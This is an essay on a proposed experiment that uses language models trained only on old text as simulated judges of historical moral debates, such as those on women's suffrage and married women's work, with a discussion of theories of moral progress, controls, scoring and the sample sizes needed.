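A simulated judge complicates the inference because it has no interests of its own. The model may have learned the opinions of men with wives, servants and seats in Parliament, but it loses nothing by changing its answer. If it accepts suffrage, Anderson can reply that the experiment removed the self-interest that she says stood in the way. If it refuses, that still wouldn't establish her explanation, because the refusal could come from the prompt or from the wording of old books. The test can bear on her view only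 to the extent that self-interest affects judgment through what people write rather than through what they stand to lose.

Anderson told Examining Ethics that even careful deliberation about real choices often goes wrong, and that philosophers' thought experiments, which she calls "simulated deliberation", deserve even less weight because nobody has to live with the result. Her reasoning also applies to a model that votes in an imaginary 1900, though she was not talking about AI.

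At least one slaveholder changed his mind about slavery after reading an argument against it, despite having a great deal to lose. According to Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery*, William Henry Brisbane of South Carolina defended slavery as editor of a Baptist newspaper in 1835. He tried to refute the educator Francis Wayland's antislavery position, failed, and came to condemn slavery. After two arrests and threats from a mob, he freed the people he held and fled to Cincinnati. Brisbane is a close historical parallel to a debate judge who switches sides. His case shows that argument could overcome one man's self-interest, but his neighbours' reaction suggests that it had little effect on them.

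Anderson's claim also doesn't easily account for reforms that protect those who can't organise, such as animals and small children. Sympathy and argument from other people must have done much to bring those reforms about.

### When people already agree

Tam accepts that power distorts moral thinking but denies that this explains one of Anderson's main examples, the campaign that led Parliament to outlaw the slave trade in 1807. Nearly all the campaigners were white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies could not take part as equals. More importantly, Tam argues that much of the British public had known slavery was wrong long before the campaign began in 1787. Even the trade's defenders in Britain mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy.

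On this view, a social norm held people back. Tam describes such norms as obligations that group members feel towards one another because each expects the others to comply, whether or not the practice is right. Many parents in imperial China knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel, but did it anyway. Tam thinks the British abolitionists succeeded by appealing to national honour, which gave people a reason to change together. Ryrie's (2022) lecture on Protestants and the slave trade similarly describes believers who felt deeply uneasy about the trade but thought that nobody could simply wish it away.

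Both sides use John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an opponent of the trade, as an example. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts Anderson's version, in which Newton had no scruples until the abolitionists challenged the trade. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind earlier and only found the courage to publish in 1788. Historians dispute this, but the two versions have different implications for a simulated judge. If Tam is right, Newton would have condemned the trade in private before reading any debate, and an experimenter would have recorded no change.

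This adds another explanation for a judge who doesn't change his verdict. He may already agree with the reform but do nothing about it. A verdict for reform could also exaggerate what argument would have achieved, because a judge who answers alone doesn't have to face his neighbours. Even professional ethicists don't reliably act on their moral thinking. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* cites research by Schwitzgebel in which ethics professors were no more likely than other philosophers to vote or to answer students' emails.

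An experimenter could ask the simulated judge whether women ought to have the vote, and whether he would sign a petition for it if his friends would find out. A large difference between the answers would favour Tam's explanation. For suffrage the difference may be small, since many opponents really thought the reform was wrong and said so in print.

### Causes that are now condemned

A test that used only successful reforms could not distinguish a debate that improves people's judgment from one that makes them accept whatever is new. Some causes that educated people once regarded as progress now look terrible. For example, many scientists and social reformers in the early twentieth century supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927.

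Earlier trends went wrong too. A character in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), an essay in dialogue form, points out that the West went from almost no colonies to a great many in the centuries after 1450. An observer in 1750 could have concluded that moral progress leads towards colonialism.

An example with invented numbers shows why such causes matter. Suppose suffrage has an 80% chance of winning before readers of 1900, whether debate favours better positions or merely favours novelty. A win for suffrage then gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Now suppose the same readers judge a debate on eugenics, which has a 70% chance of losing if debate favours better positions but only a 20% chance if it favours novelty. If eugenics loses, the odds that debate favours better positions, rather than novelty, rise by a factor of 3.5. If it wins, they fall by a factor of about 2.7.

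If eugenics won the debate, the judge could still have reasoned well from false premises. Supporters of eugenics relied on claims about heredity that later science rejected, and a debater limited to the knowledge of 1900 might have been unable to refute them. An experimenter could check by telling a second judge that the disputed claims are false. If that judge rejects eugenics, the first judge's error was mainly factual. If it still accepts eugenics, the problem is in its values or in how it weighs arguments.

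The debaters also need good arguments for the losing side, but the arguments that survive are often the winners'. How much survives from the losers varies by subject. Defenders of slavery left a large literature, including *Liberty and Slavery*, which complains that abolitionists dismissed planters' testimony by saying that owning slaves had blunted their moral sense. Sympathisers kept writing after the Civil War. Bunk's *How a Group of 19th-Century Historians Helped Relativize the Violent Legacy* describes the Dunning School, scholars whose histories of the postwar years glorified white southerners and vilified northerners and Black people. A model trained on text up to 1930 may therefore have learned a rather favourable account of the losing side. The opponents of suffrage had no comparable school of historians, so an experimenter would have to look harder for their best case.

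Including condemned causes doesn't remove the circularity, since present-day researchers also decide what to condemn. If debate led the simulated judges to favour suffrage and reject eugenics, that would show argument could lead readers of 1900 towards values like ours and not merely towards change. A realist might take this as a sign that both generations were responding to the same moral truths, but the agreement could also arise without any such truths, because present-day readers inherited many of their ideas about what makes a good argument from the readers of 1900. A better check would be a judge from a more distant tradition, such as a capable enough model of Chinese writing before 1840 judging a debate on foot-binding. Tam's point about parents would apply even there, since the judge might agree from the start that the practice was cruel and still expect his daughter to have her feet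 bound.

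## How the experiment could be run with existing models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of the whole test. *ProgressGym* and the experiment by Yakura and colleagues come closest, but neither includes a debate before a judge. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, an early talk on models of this kind, Evans proposes using them for forecasting, invention and conversation with the past, but doesn't mention moral debates. An experimenter would have to assemble the test from separately published parts.

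The experiment would take little computing power. Talkie needs about 26 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, and a short debate is little text for a model of that size to process. Finding suitable reforms is much harder, because they must have come after the model's cut-off, and enough arguments on both sides must survive from before it.

### Which reforms each model can judge

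The abolition of slavery is the reform most people would want to test, but no existing English period-trained model can judge it as an open question. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and the United States abolished it in 1865. The earliest cut-off among these models is TimeCapsuleLLM's, at 1875, so even that model was trained on years of text that treats abolition as settled.

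*Lüshi-1840* describes a model with an earlier cut-off, but one trained on Classical Chinese. That model could in principle judge slavery in China, which the Qing dynasty abolished only around 1910, if someone could find enough Chinese arguments on both sides from before 1840. Another option is to train an English model on text from before 1833. Luo and colleagues have released their collection, which starts in 1700, but ending it before 1833 would discard most of the nineteenth century and produce a model even weaker than the ones that already guess at school science questions.

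Other reforms do fall after the existing cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Models | Reform still to come | When the rules changed | Early evidence of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 | TimeCapsuleLLM | Full property rights for married women | England, 1882 | No poll |
| 1899–1900 | Mr. Chatterbox, GPT-1900 | Votes for women | Britain, 1918 and 1928; United States, 1920 | California referendum, 1896: about 45% in favour |
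| 1913 | TypewriterLM, the earliest Ranke-4B | Votes for women | Britain, 1918 and 1928; United States, 1920 | California referendum, 1911: about 51% in favour |
| 1930 | talkie | Paid work for married women | No single law; Britain's home civil service dropped its ban in 1946 | Gallup, 1936: 18% approved |
| 1930 | talkie | Marriage between people of different races | Legal throughout the United States, 1967 | Gallup, 1958: 4% approved |
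| 1930 | talkie | Legal homosexual relations | England and Wales, 1967; throughout the United States, 2003 | Gallup, 1977: 43% in favour, 43% against |

Married women's paid work is probably the best reform to start with, because talkie is the most capable of these models and Gallup asked about the subject in 1936, only six years after talkie's training text ends. Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her. By then the Depression had led many Americans to see a working wife as taking a job from a man with a family, whereas talkie's text stops little more than a year after the crash of 1929. If talkie were slightly more tolerant than the people Gallup polled, that would therefore not indicate a fault in the experiment.

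The other two reforms for talkie are harder to use. The 1977 poll came 47 years after talkie's cut-off, when England had already changed its law, so it is very weak evidence of opinion in 1930. British authorities also prosecuted a bookseller in 1898 for selling Havelock Ellis's *Sexual Inversion*, and few English writers before 1931 openly argued for legalising homosexuality, so a debater restricted to period sources would have far more material against the reform than for it.

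For suffrage, the judge should probably be American. Luo and colleagues note that the Harvard books, which make up nearly all of TypewriterLM's text, lean towards American publications, so the model is better suited to simulating a Californian voter than a Leeds schoolmaster. California's men also voted on the question twice, at dates close to the 1900 and 1913 cut-offs, and these votes are the nearest thing to an opinion poll for either model. But the men had just been through a campaign, so an experimenter who treated 45% as the level of support among people who had heard no arguments would probably set the starting point too high.

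### Checking the judge before the debate

The experimenter should first test whether the judge can follow an argument. Old reference books could supply the questions. Suppose an engineering handbook of 1890 explains why a certain kind of bridge failed, and the judge shows no sign of knowing the explanation. One debater argues for the handbook's explanation and another for a false one. If the judge picks the true explanation no more often after such debates than before them, its verdicts on reform would be worthless. The experimenter could then stop, having done little work.

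The experimenter would also need to check the judge's prior against evidence from its period. For talkie, this could include several results from Gallup's earliest polls. Besides the 18% who approved of married women earning money, about a third of Americans said in 1937 that they would vote for a qualified woman as president, and about 60% supported the death penalty for murder in 1936. A good judge should rank these three by level of support, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six, so the experimenter would want dozens of questions. Ideally, the judge's estimated percentages would also be close to the poll results.

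Yakura and colleagues have useful rules for choosing questions. A question must ask for an evaluation, so they rejected one on whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect medical research. It must also make sense in both periods. Gallup asked in 1936 about "the birth control movement", a campaign that people today would not recognise, so the researchers asked about the practice of birth control instead.

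There are no such polls for 1900, but an experimenter simulating members of Parliament could use their votes. In 1897 a women's suffrage bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons by a majority of 71, although it never became law. A simulated member of 1900 who was nearly certain to oppose suffrage would therefore represent the House poorly, even if he sounded exactly like a Victorian.

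The judge's answers could also be checked against dated text. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) inferred how attitudes to slavery and democracy changed over time. Their method represents each word in a given period as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear around it, and then measures whether it is closer to morally approving or disapproving words. Someone could do this for "suffrage" in text from the 1890s and compare the result with the judge's answers. Agreement would show only that the model had learned its archive correctly, because the measurement and the answers both come from printed text. A large disagreement would still be useful as a warning of a problem, most likely in post-training.

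Current models are unlikely to pass easily. Underwood and colleagues suggest a simpler experiment, in which a researcher takes statements from a 1910 conduct book and measures how probable each one is for different dates, countries and genres. They conclude that no model they tested scores well enough to be a firm foundation even for this.

### Limiting what the debaters can say

Present-day models would have to write most of the speeches, since the period-trained ones write too poorly. But the present-day models' training data includes the outcome of the reform and a century of later argument for it. Without restrictions on what the speeches could draw on, the experiment would test whether someone from 2026 could talk a reader of 1900 into supporting suffrage. It wouldn't show what open argument could have done at the time.

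The experimenter could give the two debaters equally long packets of passages published before the judge's cut-off. For suffrage in Britain, Parliament's record is a good source. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) analyses 6,531 speeches related to suffrage to see whether supporters and opponents reasoned differently. It separates hostile sexism, which treats women as inferior, from benevolent sexism, which praises them as delicate and in need of protection. The opposing packet should contain both kinds because they call for different replies. Pointing to women who have shown good judgment answers the claim that women lack it, but not the claim that politics would coarsen them.

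A program could then check the debaters' vocabulary, as Luo and colleagues did for TypewriterLM's training answers. If it compared each speech with the debater's packet, it would reject "sexism", a word from the 1960s, along with any statistic missing from the packet.

A vocabulary check would not reject a modern argument made in old words. For example, a debater could describe the idea of sexism at length using only the vocabulary of 1900. Each speech should therefore come with a note, hidden from the judge, identifying the source passage for every argument, and a historian should check a sample of these notes. The debater could still choose which arguments to use, and a present-day model will tend to choose those that later generations found convincing, whereas a writer of 1900 might have led with different ones.

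The experimenter can measure how much the debaters' modern skill affects the judge by running some debates made only of extracts from real speeches and pamphlets. These debates lose much of the back-and-forth that makes debate worth testing, because a pamphlet from 1894 seldom addresses the exact point the other side has just made. But if the judge moves towards reform when it reads the rewritten speeches and not when it reads the originals, that skill is probably responsible.

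Present-day debaters may also argue less forcefully against reform than for it. Having several different models each write for both sides would help a little. Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment could also rate the speeches, and the experimenter could rewrite the weaker side's speeches until the ratings were about equal.

### Running the debate and reading the verdict

Talkie's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, which must cover the question, the whole debate and the verdict. The format Carro and colleagues used with human judges would fit, since its speeches total at most 600 words, or roughly 800 tokens. TypewriterLM has room for debates several times as long, though it may not be able to make use of them.

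The experimenter should fix the debate format before anyone sees a verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, and their verdicts depended partly on the format of the discussion. An experimenter who tried several formats and reported only the one that most favoured suffrage could therefore exaggerate the effect of the arguments. The study also found that each pair of models agreed on more than half of the dilemmas before discussing them. Debate can change little in such cases, so the experimenter should avoid questions on which the judge's prior is close to 0% or 100%.

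Each debate should run twice, once with each side speaking first, and the two results should be averaged into one. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders has passed only a minimum test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better moral arguments made its verdicts more stable when the order changed, but the model also became more likely to accept whatever framing the user supplied and worse at matching fables to their morals.

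Likelihood scoring suits talkie better than free writing for the verdict, because the base model does well when scored on probabilities and very badly when it has to write an answer. The experimenter ends the text just before the verdict and compares the probabilities of two possible next words. Yakura and colleagues turned the Gallup question into a sentence that begins "A married woman taking a paying job" and stops where the judgment should come. After a debate, this unfinished sentence could be the last line of a letter from someone who has read both sides.

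Suppose talkie gives "right" a probability of 1.2% as the next word and "wrong" 4.8% (these numbers are invented, and other words share the remaining 94%). Support for married women's work is then

1.2 / (1.2 + 4.8) = 20%

If the probabilities after the debate are 2.1% and 3.9%, support has risen to 35%.

The wording of the sentence needs testing. When Yakura and colleagues asked about ending a pregnancy, talkie interpreted the phrase as childbirth, so they had to add "deliberately". With one version of the sentence on married women's work, talkie continued with a verb instead of a judgment, whatever they tried. Using several sentences and several pairs of words (such as "proper" and "improper") would protect against such problems.

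A subtler problem is that a base model continues documents. If its training text includes reports of debating societies, it may predict which side such a society would have declared the winner rather than which side a reader would have believed. Presenting the same debate as a magazine feature, a letter and a meeting report would show whether the format changes the model's verdict.

The experimenter could also give the same debates to a period persona. A persona can handle longer speeches and give its reasons, but closed models don't readily provide probabilities, so the experimenter would have to estimate them from many separate verdicts. The prompt should leave out the judge's opinion on the reform, since restating an opinion can make it harder to change. It should also leave out colourful biographical details. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), telling a model a story about earlier good or bad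 conduct changed how often it made the moral choice, by as much as 15.4 percentage points in one of Google's Gemma models. An anecdote about the schoolmaster's kindness to his sister could easily have a larger effect than the debate.

Evans describes a judge somewhere between the two, a model trained on text from every period with a date attached to each document. An experimenter could ask it to write as if it were 1900. It would still have learned from later text, as Evans accepts, but it might keep the periods apart better than a model trained without the dates. Nobody seems to have used such a model as a judge.

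### Controls

A rise from 20% to 35% after a debate could have many causes, and the controls are there to eliminate the dull ones.

The simplest condition is to ask the question without any debate. This gives the starting figure and, if the model is given a persona, repeating the question shows how much that figure varies. When Jang and colleagues asked their simulated Koreans the same questions again without any discussion, 16% of the answers changed with their main model, and the share ranged from 5% to 30% across all six models. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem because the same prompt gives the same probabilities each time.

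The judge should also give some judgments after reading speeches from only one side. If it moves towards whichever side it has just read, it is easily led, and we would learn little about it from a fair debate. If the case for reform alone moves the judge by 15 points, and the full debate also moves it by 15, the opposing speeches had no effect. That could mean the reformers answered them well, or that the judge ignored them. Testing the judge on the speeches against reform alone should help to show which.

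One control replaces the suffrage debate with an irrelevant one of the same length, style and number of turns, such as a debate on whether to adopt decimal coinage. This is needed because any passage placed before a question will change a base model's probabilities somewhat, and 600 words of earnest argument for change might make "right" a more likely next word on any subject. A stricter control keeps the suffrage debate but shuffles its sentences. If the shuffled debate changes the judge's probabilities as much as the original does, the judge is responding to words like "justice" and "liberty" and not to the reasoning that connects them.

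The next control replaces the reform with causes that people now condemn, to test whether the judge accepts any new proposal. Causes that started with similar support are hard to find. About two-thirds of Americans favoured some form of compulsory sterilisation in a 1937 *Fortune* poll, so it can't be compared directly with a reform that 18% supported, although it seems the natural choice for talkie. The experimenter would need to collect a long list of discarded proposals from old books, measure the judge's prior on each, and pick those that start near the reforms. The causes should be chosen before any debates are run, so that nobody can pick them because they lost.

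For controlled comparisons, talkie-lm provides a modern twin of talkie. Its support for married women's work is probably already so high that a debate could hardly raise it, so the two models can't simply be compared on that question. The comparison would have to use reforms that neither model clearly supports or opposes, or the factual debates from the old handbooks. In the factual debates, a large gap between the models would suggest that talkie has trouble reading the speeches.

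A second and perhaps more valuable use of the twin is to compare it with living people, since it learned from present-day text. An experimenter could give 100 short debates on current moral questions to the twin and to a few hundred people, and see whether the debates that most change people's judgments also most change the twin's. If they don't, there is little reason to think that a model built the same way from old text would respond as people did in 1930. The models of 1900 and 1913 have no such twin, so anyone testing suffrage would have to train one first.

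### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. An experimenter runs debates on several reforms and on several causes that people now condemn. The judge's average support starts at 20% for both groups. After the debates, it rises to 35% for the reforms and 30% for the condemned causes.

Percentages are awkward for comparing changes, because a gain of fifteen points means more in some places than in others. Going from 4% to 19% multiplies the odds of support by 5.6, but going from 43% to 58% multiplies them by only 1.8. The starting figures for interracial marriage and homosexuality could be about that far apart. The usual solution is log-odds:

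log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share in favour and ln is the natural logarithm. At 20% the log-odds are ln(0.20 / 0.80), or −1.39. At 35% they are −0.62, and at 30% they are −0.85. That gives:

- Shift for the reforms: −0.62 − (−1.39) = 0.77
- Shift for the condemned causes: −0.85 − (−1.39) = 0.54
- Difference: 0.77 − 0.54 = 0.23

So about 70% of the movement towards the reforms also occurred for causes that nobody would want debate to favour. Only the remaining 0.23 could be evidence that debate favours the better proposals. The odds of support after debate were therefore about 26% higher for the reforms than for the condemned causes. Reporting only that "support for reform nearly doubles" would be accurate but badly misleading.

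Log-odds also suit likelihood scoring. If talkie is more likely to write "wrong" than "right" by the same factor on every subject, that factor cancels when the experimenter subtracts the log-odds before the debate from the log-odds after it. *Echoes of Deeds* reports its results in both points and log-odds, which is a good practice to copy. Its largest shift was 15.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 24.6), with a log-odds shift of 1.65.

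### How many debates it would take

Suppose each debate ends in a yes or a no, and the experimenter compares the share of yes verdicts in two arms, reforms and condemned causes. The standard formula for the number of debates in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For shares of 45% and 55%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 debates per arm. Detecting the difference in the worked example, 35% against 30%, would take about 1,370 per arm.

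Likelihood scoring can reduce the number of debates needed because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. If the judge's support had a standard deviation of 20 points across debates, about 63 debates per arm would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

The formula assumes that the debates are independent, and they wouldn't be. Running the same transcript again adds nothing, because talkie will give the same probabilities. New speeches on the same reform add something, but much less than a new reform would. If the judge has a soft spot for working wives, all the debates on working wives will tend to come out the same way. Statisticians handle this by dividing the number of debates by

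1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of debates on each reform and r is the correlation between their results. Take ten reforms with 39 debates each and a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess. The 390 debates are then worth 390 / 12.4, or about 31 independent ones. Running thousands more on the same ten reforms would never bring the total above 33. To match 390 independent debates, the experimenter would need at least 117 reforms, and an equally long list of condemned causes for the other arm.

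Finding 117 suitable reforms would be hard. Talkie's cut-off leaves a few large ones and perhaps a few dozen smaller ones, such as particular rules on divorce, school punishment or prisons, so the experiment can't yet support a claim about moral reforms in general. It could test the narrower claim that short debates made of period arguments move talkie more towards accepting married women's work than towards three named causes. That would take many different debates on each question, but not many questions. The result would still apply to only one judge, however many transcripts were used.

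### Results that would count against the method

An experimenter who has seen the verdicts can explain away almost any of them, for example by attributing a refusal to the stubbornness of the period or a change of mind to the power of argument. To prevent this, the experimenter should publish, before collecting any verdicts, which results would mean that the judge can't be trusted. The thresholds here are suggestions.

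- In debates on facts from old reference books, the judge's accuracy rises by less than ten points. It isn't following the arguments.
- On a set of at least thirty poll questions from the late 1930s, talkie's answers are no closer to the polls than its modern twin's answers are. Its old training text has then brought it no nearer to the public of its own time.
- Shuffled sentences or a debate on coinage produce more than half of the shift that the real debate produces.
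- Changing which side speaks first makes more difference than having the debate at all.
- Two sentences with the same meaning lead to opposite verdicts on the reform.
- The debates that move living people don't move the modern twin.

If debate shifts the model as much toward condemned causes as toward reforms, a verdict for suffrage would not be evidence that debate corrected a moral mistake. But the model might still accurately represent readers in 1930, who could have been as open to a clever case for a bad cause as for a good one.

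A judge that never changes its answer is also hard to interpret, but the factual debates can help. If talkie changes its answers about bridges when the other side has the better argument, but keeps its answer about working wives through several hundred debates, we can at least rule out a general inability to learn from the text it is given. If its answers about bridges never change either, the experiment has measured only the limits of a 13-billion-parameter model.
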